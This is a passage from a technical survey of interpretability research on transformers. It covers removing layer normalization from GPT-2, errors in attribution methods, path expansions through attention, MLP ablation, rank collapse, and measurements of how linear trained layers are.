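which is the contribution of everything *else* in the stream, multiplied by the change in $1/\sigma$. This can be large even for a minor component. If everything else gives a token a logit of 20, and deleting one attention head changes $\sigma$ by 1%, the error is about 0.2, which may well exceed the head's own attribution. Nor does the relative error go away for very small components, because the error shrinks in proportion to the component, just as the attribution does. The exception is a component perpendicular to the residual vector, which has almost no effect on $\sigma$ if it is small.

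Unlike direct effects, DLAs add up to the logit. The other component in the example, $(3, 0)$, has a DLA of 0.85, which brings the sum of the two DLAs to the logit. Its direct effect is also 0.85, but the two direct effects add up to only 0.28. DLA correctly divides up a logit that the model has already produced, but it only approximates the effect of deleting a component.

### Removing normalization from a trained model

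If $\sigma$ were the same for all tokens, freezing it would not change the model's output. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) reports that $\sigma$ varies little between prompts in GPT-2 Small, except at the first position and at the marker that separates documents. Even so, replacing $\sigma$ by its average in every layer at once broke the model, and fine-tuning did not repair it. The loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, compared with 10.8 for guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens.

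Much of the error from freezing layer normalization's scale at its average probably comes from tokens with unusually long residual vectors. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues found that the first token's residual vector grows to a length of about 3,600 in the early layers, close to ten times the length of the others. One such token barely changes the average over a long text, so with a frozen scale its normalized vector would be nearly ten times too long. The error would then spread to other tokens, because the first token attracts at least 30% of the attention in 55% of the original model's heads. A frozen scale also doesn't correct an overlong vector at the next layer, as ordinary normalization would.

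Heimersheim therefore removed the normalizations one at a time, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to the whole GPT-2 family. The procedure has the following steps.

1. Fine-tune the model for a short time with all its normalizations in place.
2. Treat the normalization before each attention layer as two separate blocks, one for the queries and keys and one for the values. The value block is more sensitive to freezing.
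3. In the first layer's MLP block, replace $\sigma$ by its average. Fine-tune for a few steps, then do the same in the next layer, and so on to the last.
4. Repeat this for all the query-key blocks, then for all the value blocks, and finally for the normalization before the unembedding.
5. Fine-tune a little longer. The remaining operations are all linear and can be folded.

Baroni and colleagues remove 37 blocks from GPT-2 Small this way between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step run, with about half a million tokens per step. Removing the 145 blocks in GPT-2 XL takes until step 722. The loss usually jumps after a removal and then recovers.

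The two versions handle unusual tokens differently. Heimersheim gives the first position and the document marker their own, larger constant, and removes these special cases at the end. Baroni and colleagues add an auxiliary loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda \cdot \text{mean}_t\,(\sigma_t - \hat\sigma)^2 ,$$

where $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation at position $t$ just before the final normalization, $\hat\sigma$ is its average over ordinary tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An earlier version of their method without this loss worked for GPT-2 Small but not for the larger models.

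Normalization can be removed from all the layers together instead of one block at a time. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) does this gradually. Each layer outputs $g$ times the normalized vector plus $1 - g$ times a fixed rescaling, and $g$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 in all of them. This also works on every size of GPT-2, so the model apparently breaks because of sudden changes.

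### What removal costs

The table gives the losses Baroni and colleagues measured, first for the fine-tuned control and then for the model without normalization. OpenWebText is the collection of web pages used for fine-tuning. The Pile is a more varied collection that includes code and legal documents, and its filtered version leaves out texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | OpenWebText | Filtered Pile | Unfiltered Pile |
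|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 → 3.080 (+0.067) | 2.811 → 2.876 (+0.065) | 2.851 → 2.885 (+0.034) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 → 2.764 (+0.025) | 2.572 → 2.635 (+0.063) | 2.575 → 2.658 (+0.083) |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 → 2.638 (+0.014) | 2.507 → 2.516 (+0.009) | 2.623 → 2.750 (+0.127) |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 → 2.505 (+0.025) | 2.382 → 2.399 (+0.017) | 2.467 → 130.2 |

Removing layer normalization raises the loss on OpenWebText slightly at every model size. Longer fine-tuning doesn't eliminate the increase, though Baroni and colleagues had expected it to. Heimersheim got a similar result for GPT-2 Small, with a loss of 3.000 against 2.966 for the control. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense reasoning, was half a percentage point lower. Heimersheim roughly estimates that shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters would raise the loss by 0.05.

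The mean loss of 130 for GPT-2 XL comes from three texts out of about 10,000. They contain characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations that were missing from the fine-tuning data. The loss reaches 5 million at some of these tokens. The three texts have about 1,000 tokens each, so their loss must average more than 400,000 per token to produce a mean of 130 over the whole set. In one of them, a piece of code, the loss jumps to 600,000 at a single token and stays in the tens or hundreds of thousands afterwards, presumably because later positions attend to that token's oversized vector. The median loss over all tokens is 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01.

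GPT-2 XL couldn't produce such losses with its final normalization in place, because that normalization puts a fixed limit on the logits. The model's residual vectors have 1,600 entries, so every normalized vector has length $\sqrt{1600} = 40$ before the multiplication by $\gamma$. Without the division, the logits have no such limit. The gradual method of Kanavalau and colleagues, with an auxiliary loss that holds the scale at a fixed value, avoids this failure. It gives GPT-2 XL a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile with no normalization left, and 2.53 if the final normalization stays.

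The three texts show that filtered test data can mislead when measuring deviation. Baroni and colleagues created the filtered set after noticing very high losses on certain tokens, so removing layer normalization was likely to look good on it. The result on that set is valid, but only for text resembling the fine-tuning data.

### Attribution errors before and after removal

Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution (DLA), a linearized estimate, with the direct effect of each attention head in GPT-2 Small. They measured effects on the logit of the correct next token, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. The error was 49% in the original model (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%) and 58% in the fine-tuned control. Without normalization the error has to be 0%, because the two formulas are the same when $\sigma$ is constant.

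An error of about half is serious for a method used to decide which heads matter. The figure may somewhat overstate the practical problem, because an error that shifts every token's logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, and the difference between two tokens' logits could be more accurate than either logit alone. The figure covers only the last of GPT-2 Small's 25 normalizations, so a model that keeps this one and loses the other 24, the more stable setting in Kanavalau and colleagues' work, would still have a DLA error.

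Removing layer normalization did not improve *attribution patching*, which approximates a slower method called activation patching. Activation patching runs the model on an altered prompt, replaces one internal activation with its value from the original prompt, and records how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates that change by multiplying the gradient of the output by the difference between the two activations. Interpretability researchers had blamed normalization for much of the estimate's error. For instance, if a patch only makes the residual vector longer or shorter, the normalized vector doesn't change and the gradient in that direction is zero.

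Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people receives something. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where the approximation is known to be poor. Averaged over layers, the summed error was 0.026 higher without normalization than in the control, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so removing normalization had essentially no effect. A patch to an early layer passes through many softmaxes and MLPs on its way to the output, and these probably cause most of the error. If so, removing normalization alone wouldn't make an identity that covers several layers much more accurate.

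### What the original models used the division for

Heimersheim takes the small increase in loss as evidence that freezing the scale "probably does not obscure important model behaviour". Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalization can't play a substantial role in language modelling. Both conclusions are reasonable for the fine-tuned models but not for the originals because, as with softmax, retraining can change how a model computes a result without changing the result.

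In the two-dimensional example, the component $(0, 4)$ lowers the logit from 1.41 to 0.85 by increasing $\sigma$. Freezing $\sigma$ at 2.12, its value without the component, removes this effect. Fine-tuning can then restore the original logit by changing the component's output to $(-1.2, 0)$, which gives $(3 - 1.2)/2.12 \approx 0.85$. The new model is linear and gives the right answer, but a linear account of the old model would have attributed no effect to the component.

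GPT-2's *confidence neurons* are real components of this kind. These neurons in the last MLP have large output weights but shift all the logits by nearly the same amount, which doesn't affect the probabilities. They make the model more or less confident by changing $\sigma$, which scales the differences between logits. Baroni and colleagues identified the same three strongest confidence neurons in every version of GPT-2 Medium and replaced each one's activation with its average. This increased the original model's loss for all three neurons but had no effect in the model without normalization. The effect was also much weaker in the fine-tuned control, so the fine-tuning itself caused part of the change.

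The new model is also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints 0.0019 for the original model, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020.) Losing the confidence neurons may be only part of the reason. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that with a final normalization, making the last residual vector longer can't reduce the loss. Without one, lengthening the vector reduces the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit, so training pushes the logits to grow. For example, if there are only two tokens and the correct one leads by 1, doubling the vector's length reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.13.

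The norm of the first token's vector also stays between about 300 and 500 through all the layers, instead of growing to 3,600. The auxiliary loss directly rewards this uniformity, though Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without it. Normalization is linear exactly when $\sigma$ is uniform, so the procedure moves the model toward the simplified variant before anyone measures the difference.

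Freezing one normalization at a time in the original model, without fine-tuning, would give a better estimate of that model's deviation. The relative spread of $\sigma$ across tokens gives the immediate error in the next layer's input. The error at the first position should be reported separately, because an average over a thousand tokens would hide it.

### Normalization in small regression models

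None of the GPT-2 experiments tests the gradient-step identity. Von Oswald and colleagues tested it on their regression prompts by putting layer normalization in front of a single linear attention layer and training the model from scratch. This model had a higher loss than one gradient step, and its predictions aligned less closely with gradient descent than those of the model without normalization. A two-layer model with normalization only between the layers stayed closer to gradient descent but still did worse than two gradient steps. Adding heads didn't help much.

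They attribute the result to normalization destroying information about the inputs and labels, as it did when it made the tokens $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$ identical. Most of their tokens had only 11 entries, ten for the input and one for the label. Normalization removes two degrees of freedom from each token, so the result probably overstates the damage in a language model.

The normalized models did better than gradient descent in one test, on inputs much larger than those in training. Von Oswald and colleagues speculate that normalization helps the model generalize. Simple scaling could account for much of the advantage. If all the inputs become three times as large, the correct answers also triple. A gradient step from zero with the same learning rate multiplies a label by two inputs, so its prediction becomes 27 times as large. The prediction of a single normalized layer doesn't grow at all,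 which is also wrong, but by less.

Normalization can also do useful work in such a model. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, constructs a two-layer linear attention model that uses it to find the least-squares line directly. The slope of that line is $C_{xy}/V$, the covariance of inputs and labels divided by the variance of the inputs. Linear attention can compute both quantities, but it only multiplies and adds, so it can't divide one by the other. In the second layer of the construction, the attention output at each position is approximately

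$$(V,\;\; \epsilon\, C_{xy}\Delta x,\;\; -\epsilon\, C_{xy}\Delta x,\;\; -V),$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance of that position's input from the mean and $\epsilon$ is a very small constant. The mean of the four entries is zero and their standard deviation is close to $V/\sqrt{2}$. Dividing by it turns the second entry into $\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon\,(C_{xy}/V)\,\Delta x$, which contains the slope.

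Unlike GPT-2, this model normalizes the output of attention instead of its input. It needs long prompts to be accurate because the query token distorts the averages. Hagiwara reports that a model trained to give least-squares predictions, with a penalty that favours sparse weights, mainly learned this method rather than gradient steps.

Freezing the scale $\sigma$ would give the model the wrong slope when the input variance changes. If $\sigma$ is recorded on one prompt and the next prompt's inputs are spread twice as widely, $V$ is four times as large and the frozen model's slope is four times too steep. If every test prompt had the same input variance, freezing would do no harm, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the normalization didn't matter. The test inputs therefore have to vary in whatever quantity $\sigma$ might measure.

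### Newer architectures

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 normalizations from a model the size of GPT-2 Small. The model uses a piecewise-linear function in its MLPs and replaces softmax with sparsemax, which can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. The loss on OpenWebText rose by only 0.0087. This was a single run, and the removal involved 5,000 training steps that the comparison model didn't have, so the increase caused by the removal itself may be larger.

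Another line of work replaces normalization with a tanh function and trains from scratch. Tanh is also nonlinear, so this isn't removal in the sense needed for an identity, but the results suggest that findings on GPT-2 may not transfer to other designs. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (Verma, 2026), two of six small Llama-style models with tanh never improved on their initial loss, while none of the GPT-2-style models failed this way. Verma traces the failure to Llama's gated MLPs, which multiply two activations together and can push the tanh into its flat region.

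Kanavalau and colleagues removed normalization from models with gated MLPs and RMSNorm while training them on a collection of simple children's stories. When they removed only the internal normalizations, the loss was 0.7% to 1.5% higher than in ordinary models of the same size. When they also removed the final one, it was 0.8% to 1.8% higher, excluding one failed run. The largest model had 30 million parameters, and the experiments didn't cover the extreme activations that occur in much larger language models, where a fixed scale would be most likely to fail.

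## Testing attention-only results against models with MLPs

The path expansion requires removing both the normalization and the MLPs, and a transformer depends much more on its MLPs than on its normalization. Elhage and colleagues note that MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Attention-only analysis covers less than the remaining third, because many attention heads exchange information with MLPs.

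### Paths through frozen attention

A head with frozen attention weights multiplies each vector by the fixed matrix $PW_V$ and mixes the positions using the weights $a_{ij}$. In a chain of two heads, the second head's matrix multiplies the first's, and token $k$ reaches position $i$ with weight $\sum_j a^{(2)}_{ij} a^{(1)}_{jk}$.

The direct path depends only on the current token, so it can learn only which token tends to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A path through one head adds the influence of an earlier token. A chain of heads can reach further. For example, two chained heads that each attend to the previous token reach two tokens back.

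GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so without MLPs it would have $13^{12}$ paths, about 23 trillion. Elhage and colleagues therefore group the paths by *order*, the number of heads a path passes through, and measure each order's effect on the loss:

1. Run the model normally and record all the attention weights.
2. Run it again with the weights fixed at those values. Save each head's output, but add nothing to the residual stream. Only the direct path reaches the logits.
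3. Run it again, adding the saved outputs in place of the new ones, and save the new ones. The outputs added here came from heads that received only the token embeddings, so this run includes exactly the paths of order zero and one.
4. Repeat. Each run admits one more order, and the drop in loss from the previous run is that order's marginal effect.

Suppose the residual stream is a single number that starts at 1, and two frozen heads in turn add 0.5 and 0.4 times its current value. The full output is $1.5 \cdot 1.4 = 2.1$, and successive runs that include paths up to order zero, one and two give 1, 1.9 and 2.1. If this number is the correct token's logit lead over a single alternative, the losses are 0.313, 0.139 and 0.116 nats. Adding the second-order path last lowers the loss by 0.024 nats, but adding it to the direct path alone would have lowered the loss by 0.050. A marginal effect can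 therefore be small partly because the lower-order paths were added first.

Elhage and colleagues found that second-order paths, which chain two heads together, had a small marginal effect on the loss in their two-layer attention-only model, so they concentrated on the direct path and the single heads, especially those in the second layer. A diagram of how strongly the heads' weight matrices interact had also supported this choice. They later found a bug in that diagram, and the corrected version shows more interaction between heads, but the bug didn't affect the loss measurement. They expect chains to matter more in larger models, which have many more of them.

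Freezing the attention weights also hides one kind of interaction between layers. The model contains *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. They can do this only because a first-layer head writes information about each position's previous token into the residual stream. This information changes the induction heads' keys, and hence the attention weights that the first run records. The algorithm counts the induction heads' effect as a first-order path, even though it takes two layers to produce.

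### Where an MLP breaks the sum

Suppose two paths contribute 3 and $-2$ to the input of an MLP neuron, and the neuron uses a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The neuron outputs 1. If each contribution passed through the ReLU separately, the outputs would be 3 and 0, which sum to 3. The difference of $-2$ depends on both paths together, and the expansion has no term for it. GELU causes the same problem.

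The expansion still works on either side of the nonlinear function. The input to the first MLP's neurons is a sum over paths from the tokens, and the last MLP's activations affect the logits through a fixed matrix (again ignoring normalization). One can also record every MLP's output on a prompt and treat it as an extra starting point for paths. The logits for that prompt are then an exact sum, but the sum doesn't explain how the MLP outputs depend on the tokens. Replacement models built from frozen attention, discussed in the next section, are meant to explain this.

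In a model with MLPs, the order-by-order algorithm no longer attributes differences in loss to groups of paths, because each MLP responds nonlinearly to an incomplete input in the earlier runs. The algorithm can still appear to work, since the last run reproduces the full model's loss if one saves and re-adds the MLP outputs along with the head outputs. This happens however nonlinear the components are, because the first component's output is correct after one run, the second's after two, and so on. Recovering the full loss is therefore a check on the code and doesn't show that the expansion is valid.

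### What to put in place of an MLP

The usual way to estimate the MLPs' contribution is to replace their outputs and measure the increase in loss, which depends on the replacement used. Let $m$ be one entry of an MLP's output, with mean $\bar m$ and variance $\rho^2$ over a set of prompts. The table shows the expected squared change in $m$ for each replacement, with an example in which $m$ is 4 or 6 equally often.

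| Replacement | Expected squared change | Example | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\bar m^2 + \rho^2$ | 26 | Removes a constant that an attention-only model could include as a bias |
| Mean output | $\rho^2$ | 1 | May be a value the MLP never produces |
| Output from another random prompt (resampling) | $2\rho^2$ | 2 | Adds wrong information as well as removing the right information |

In the example, nearly all of the damage from zeroing comes from removing the constant 5, which doesn't depend on the prompt. Resampling keeps each value realistic, but an output recorded on a French text may push predictions on an English text toward French words, which could be worse than having no information. Substituting the mean avoids both problems, but later layers may work poorly when given an average they never received in training.

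Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead replace a component's output with the constant that gives the ablated model the lowest expected loss. On the data used to choose it, this constant can't do worse than zero or the mean. It can't do worse than resampling on average either, since each resampled output is a constant chosen without regard to the prompt. They report finding smaller sets of components that suffice for a task, with lower loss, than earlier ablations did. The method also suits the question here, because an attention-only model can include any constant. The constant has to be fitted on separate data from the test.

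All four replacements remove the linear part of the MLP along with the nonlinear part. For example, if $m = 5 + h$, where $h$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the MLP is exactly linear and the path expansion could include it as another matrix, but mean ablation would still give an error of 1. These ablations therefore tend to overstate how much the nonlinearity matters. Replacing the MLP with its best linear fit would be a fairer test.

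The experimenter also has to decide whether to keep the attention weights at their recorded values or recompute them without the MLPs. Keeping them tests the sum over paths, but the result still includes any influence the MLPs had on where the heads attend. Recomputing them tests how well the heads perform without that influence. The two losses could differ substantially, so it's worth reporting both.

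### Rank collapse in pure attention

In *Attention is not all you need*, Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) use a similar sum over paths to analyze a simplified transformer that keeps the softmax but has no MLPs or residual connections. They prove that stacking its layers makes all the tokens in a prompt converge to the same vector if the weights and the initial differences between tokens are small enough. Full transformers don't have this property.

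To measure this, they put the token vectors in the rows of a matrix $X$ and subtract from every row the single vector $x$ that fits them best:

$$R = X - \mathbf{1}x^\top .$$

They call $R$ the residual, but this report calls it the *spread* to avoid confusion with the residual stream. If the spread is zero, all the tokens are identical and $X$ has rank one. In models, they report the size of the spread relative to the size of $X$. The size of a matrix here is the geometric mean of its largest row sum and largest column sum of absolute values.

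The spread shrinks very fast. Let $r$ be its size.

1. Each token is the shared vector plus a deviation of size about $r$.
2. Any part of the scores that is the same for every key cancels in the softmax. Of what remains, only products of two deviations differ between queries, and these have size about $r^2$.
3. The attention weights of different queries therefore differ by only about $r^2$.
4. The weights sum to one, so the shared part of the values comes out the same for every query. The differences in weights matter only where they multiply deviations, so the outputs differ by about $r^3$.

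This gives a bound of the form $r_{\ell+1} \le c\, r_\ell^3$, where $c$ grows with the size of the weights and the number of heads. With $c = 1$ and a starting spread of 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than $10^{-8}$ after three. The exponent grows exponentially with depth, so the convergence is *doubly exponential*. With a starting spread of 1.5, the bound grows with depth, so it doesn't guarantee convergence. However, Dong and colleagues observed collapse well outside the range where they could prove it.

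In a network of 12 layers with 12 heads each, every path passes through 12 heads if there are no residual connections. Residual connections add shorter paths, including 9,504 through two heads, 144 through one, and a direct path that leaves the tokens unchanged. Dong and colleagues prove that with residual connections, there are infinitely many choices of weights for which the spread never falls below its starting value, even at infinite depth. Their simplest example sets all the value matrices to zero, so the proof doesn't show that trained weights behave this way. They leave a tight lower bound as an open problem.

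Adding MLPs without residual connections multiplies $c$ by the MLP's Lipschitz constant. This loosens the upper bound, so the collapse could be slower, but a looser bound doesn't prove that it is.

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, using 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the residual connections, the relative spread fell rapidly toward zero in all three models, both before and after training. With residual connections and MLPs, it didn't collapse. Restoring only the MLPs didn't seem to help, but Dong and colleagues warn against relying on this result, because the MLPs then receive inputs very unlike those in training. They expect retraining would slow the collapse.

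A smaller experiment partly avoids this problem. A single layer was trained to predict the next point on each of two circular arcs, and was then applied repeatedly to its own output. With neither an MLP nor a residual connection, the two predicted paths converged to the same point. Training the layer with either one stopped or greatly slowed the convergence. MLPs can therefore counteract collapse in a network trained without residual connections, at least in two dimensions.

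In another test, Dong and colleagues trained six-layer models on three tasks (memorizing random labels, sorting letters and finding the convex hull of a set of points) and made predictions from paths of a single length. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 0.8, 0.6 and 0.65 respectively, while long paths did little better than guessing. They conclude that transformers rely almost entirely on short paths. But their procedure removes the short paths when it tests the long ones, so it would miss long paths that only make small corrections to the short paths' predictions. The cumulative procedure of Elhage and colleagues would detect such corrections.

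### Layer normalization and rank collapse

Dong and colleagues also claimed that layer normalization plays no role in rank collapse. They wrote it as multiplication by a matrix that depends on the input, and such a multiplication can't raise a matrix's rank. Their formula divides each feature by its standard deviation across tokens, whereas standard layer normalization works on one token at a time. The larger problem is that a network approaching collapse doesn't yet have rank one, and normalization can magnify the small differences that remain. The tokens $(10.1, 10, 9.9)$ and $(9.9, 10, 10.1)$ have a relative spread of about 1%. After normalization they are $(1.22, 0, -1.22)$ and $(-1.22, 0, 1.22)$, with a relative spread of 100%. (RMSNorm would leave them nearly identical, because it keeps the mean.)

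Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) correct the claim in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers*. With layer normalization, attention still collapses exponentially for certain classes of value matrices, but not in general. Pure attention also collapses exponentially with a mask, which restricts the positions a token can attend to, but masks that allow only nearby or selected positions provably slow the collapse. The result of a test that removes only the residual connections and the MLPs therefore also depends on the model's normalization and mask.

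### A linear MLP and a shared mean

For regression, one can calculate part of the gap before training. In the usual tasks, the hidden weight vector $w$ averages zero over prompts. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (Zhang, Wu and Bartlett, 2024) gives it a nonzero mean $w^*$, so that all the tasks have something in common. The paper compares one layer of linear attention with a *linear transformer block*, which adds an MLP without the nonlinearity.

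The source of the error is visible in one dimension. Suppose there is no noise, the inputs are standard Gaussian, and $w$ has variance 1. Let $S$ be the average of $x_i^2$ over the $N$ examples. A gradient step from zero estimates the slope as $\eta w S$. Because $S$ varies randomly from prompt to prompt, the error is proportional to the whole of $w$, and with the best learning rate its expected square is

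$$\frac{2}{N+2}\,\bigl((w^*)^2 + 1\bigr).$$

A step that starts from $w^*$ only has to estimate the difference $w - w^*$, and its expected squared error is $2/(N+2)$. With $w^* = 10$ and 40 examples, this error is 0.048, compared with 4.8 for a step that starts from zero.

Linear attention can't start from $w^*$ in this setup, because the query token is $(x_q, 0)$ and the prediction is its last entry after the attention layer. The residual connection adds only that zero, so the whole prediction has to come from averages over the examples, which carry sampling error. Von Oswald and colleagues avoided the problem by putting the starting prediction, $-W_0 x_q$, into the query token by hand.

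The linear MLP removes the need for this. The calculation in Zhang and colleagues' construction, with a starting point $w_0$ and a matrix $\Gamma$ of learning rates, is as follows.

1. Attention adds $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i \cdot \Gamma x_q)\,(-x_i,\; y_i)$ to the query token.
2. The row of the MLP's matrix that produces the last entry is $(w_0, 1)$. Applied to the updated token, it gives
$$w_0 \cdot x_q + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - w_0 \cdot x_i)\,(x_i \cdot \Gamma x_q).$$

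The first term is the starting prediction and the second is a preconditioned gradient step. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the data, every block with the lowest possible error computes this function with $w_0 = w^*$. That error doesn't depend on $w^*$. For inputs with unit variance in every direction, the best linear attention layer has an error larger by at least

$$\frac{2\,\lVert w^* \rVert^2}{3(N+1)} .$$

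No choice of attention weights removes the gap, but it shrinks as $1/N$ when the prompt gets longer and $w^*$ stays fixed.

Only one row of the MLP's matrix affects the prediction, so the MLP acts as a trained readout. It provides a direct path from $x_q$ to the output. The attention-only transformers of Elhage and colleagues already have such a path through their unembedding. The theorem therefore applies to linear attention with a fixed readout, not to every model without MLPs.

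Zhang and colleagues also trained six-layer GPT-2 models, with and without MLPs, on prompts of 40 noiseless examples with 20-dimensional inputs.

| Mean of $w$ | Loss with MLPs | Loss without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry 0 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| Every entry 10 | 0.013 | 8.871 |

Much of the increase in loss without MLPs comes from larger labels. The labels' mean square rises from 20 to 2,020, so at the same relative accuracy, the loss would be 101 times as high, or about 2.4 without MLPs and 0.3 with them. The actual loss was almost four times that level without MLPs and less than a twentieth of it with them. This fits the explanation that only the model with MLPs made good use of the shared mean.

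This comparison isn't a clean test of the theorem. Forty noiseless examples determine a 20-dimensional $w$ exactly, so a good enough method wouldn't need the mean. If the models had a trained output layer, as GPT-2 normally does, they also had a direct path without any MLP. Removing the MLPs also removed their nonlinearity and most of each layer's parameters. Testing models with linear MLPs, or with extra attention layers in place of the MLPs, would help separate these causes.

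### Comparing the gaps

The three cases call for different responses. Leaving out second-order paths changes the two-layer model's loss slightly, so one can treat them as a correction. But that correction applies only within an attention-only model and doesn't estimate what MLPs would add. Rank collapse can't be corrected this way, because full models do the opposite of what pure attention does. In the regression case, the formula gives a minimum error in advance, so an experimenter can tell whether linear attention will be inadequate for a given $w^*$ and prompt length.

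Both larger gaps arise when the simplified variant lacks a direct path from the input to the output. It makes sense to restore that path and measure again before attributing a large deviation to the nonlinearity of the MLPs.

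## Measuring how close a trained layer or model is to linear

Once the direct path is restored, the remaining deviation comes from nonlinearity, and measuring it requires deciding what the output should be linear *in*. One matrix may give a good *global fit* to a layer's outputs across many inputs. A layer may also act like a linear map near one particular input, with a different *local map* for other inputs. Or the output may be close to linear in the model's weights, which matters for predicting how training will go. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the others.

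The choice between a local and a global linear map matters greatly for the gradient-step identity. On one prompt, linear attention multiplies the query $x_q$ by a fixed matrix $\Delta W$, so the local map is exact for every query. But $\Delta W$ depends on the prompt's examples, and it averages zero over prompts if the hidden weights do. The best single matrix for all prompts is then zero, which explains none of the variance in the query's update, so even a layer that implemented the identity perfectly would fail the global test.

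### One matrix for many inputs

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, define a global *linearity score*. Let the rows of $X$ be the token vectors that enter a transformer block, and let the rows of $Y$ be the vectors that leave it. Subtract the mean from each column, then divide each matrix by the square root of its summed squared entries to get $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. The score is

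$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y \rVert^2 ,$$

which is the explained variance of the best linear fit. All the language models they tested, including members of the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, scored close to 1, with a headline figure of 0.99.

Most of this comes from the residual connection. Suppose a block adds a vector a tenth the size of its input, and no linear map of the input can predict any of that vector. The best fit then copies the input ($A$ is proportional to the identity matrix) and misses the whole addition. If the input has a total variance of 1, the output has 1.01 and the error is 0.01, so the score is $1 - 0.01/1.01 \approx 0.99$, even though the block's own contribution would score 0 by itself. Any block that adds a tenth of its input's size scores at least 0.987, because copying the input is enough to reach that score.

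Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that the small size of the blocks' outputs partly explains the high linearity. When they subtracted each block's input from its output and scored only the difference, linearity fell significantly.

*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applied the score to LLaVA-NeXT and OmniFusion, two models that take images as well as text. On 16 school science questions, text and image tokens both scored close to 1 across the 32 layers. The text result is very weak evidence of linearity, because the sample had only 1,563 text tokens and each was a vector of 4,096 entries. When there are fewer tokens than entries and the token vectors are linearly independent, some matrix fits any outputs exactly, even random ones. For the 21,964 image tokens, a fit to pure noise would score about $4{,}096/21{,}964$, or 0.19. Fitting the matrix on some tokens and scoring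 it on others avoids the problem.

Mussabayev and Mussabayev also report high scores with the residual part removed, but their printed formula doesn't remove it. The formula fits $\tilde X A$ to the difference $\tilde Y - \tilde X$. Since $A$ can be any matrix, replacing it with $A - I$ gives back the original problem with the same minimum. Scoring the update alone requires normalizing the difference again after subtracting.

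A low score for the update doesn't prove nonlinearity either. The matrix $A$ works on one position at a time, but attention brings in vectors from other positions. A head that always copies the previous token's vector is linear in the prompt, yet it scores 0 if neighbouring vectors are uncorrelated. MLPs don't have this problem because they work on each position separately.

### Linear fits to single MLPs

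Zhao, Pascual and colleagues (2021) made an early measurement in *Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT*. They trained a linear layer to imitate each attention and MLP component of BERT, and scored it by the average cosine similarity $\gamma$ between its outputs and the component's. Vectors in BERT tend to point in similar directions, so even random pairs have some average similarity $c$. They corrected for this by rescaling the score to $(\gamma - c)/(1 - c)$. For example, a raw score of 0.9 with $c = 0.6$ becomes 0.75.

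The MLPs were less linear in the middle layers than near the input and output. Zhao and colleagues then replaced the MLPs with their linear imitations, working backwards from the last layer, and fine-tuned the result. This worked about as badly as deleting the MLPs. They conclude that only the nonlinear part of an MLP contributes to performance. Fine-tuning may instead have led the remaining layers to compute the linear part, making the imitations redundant.

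*How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (Whipp, 2026) avoids several of these problems. Whipp fits the MLP's output without the residual stream, solves for the best linear map exactly, and measures explained variance on held-out tokens. For the second MLP of GPT-2 Small, the exact solution explains 95% of the variance, but a linear layer trained for 3,000 steps explained only 25%, because a few activations with huge variance slow the training.

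Linearity scores for GPT-2 Small's twelve MLPs ranged from 0.996 in the third layer to 0.22 in the ninth. Pythia-160m has the same width, depth and activation function, but its second MLP scored 0.45, compared with 0.95 for GPT-2's. Linearity therefore depends on what a model has learned, so one model's score can't be assumed to hold for another. Each model's pattern across layers was nearly the same on encyclopedia articles, a novel and a book of puzzles. Individual values are less certain, since GPT-2's eleventh MLP scored 0.67 in the main survey, 0.74 with more tokens and 0.43 in a cross-validation.

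Explained variance also favours the largest outputs. The third MLP of GPT-2 Small owes its 0.996 almost entirely to one direction with enormous variance, and the median entry of its output scored only 0.16. Whipp therefore also put each linear fit into the running model and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, with these results:

| MLP replaced | Explained variance | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
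| GPT-2 Small, layer 1 | 0.79 | 2.6 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 2 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 1 | 0.92 | 52 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 2 | 0.45 | 63 |
| Llama-160m, layer 1 | 0.96 | 76 |
| Llama-160m, layer 4 | 0.98 | 40 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, two layers | 0.04 to 0.07 | 2.9 to 5.1 |

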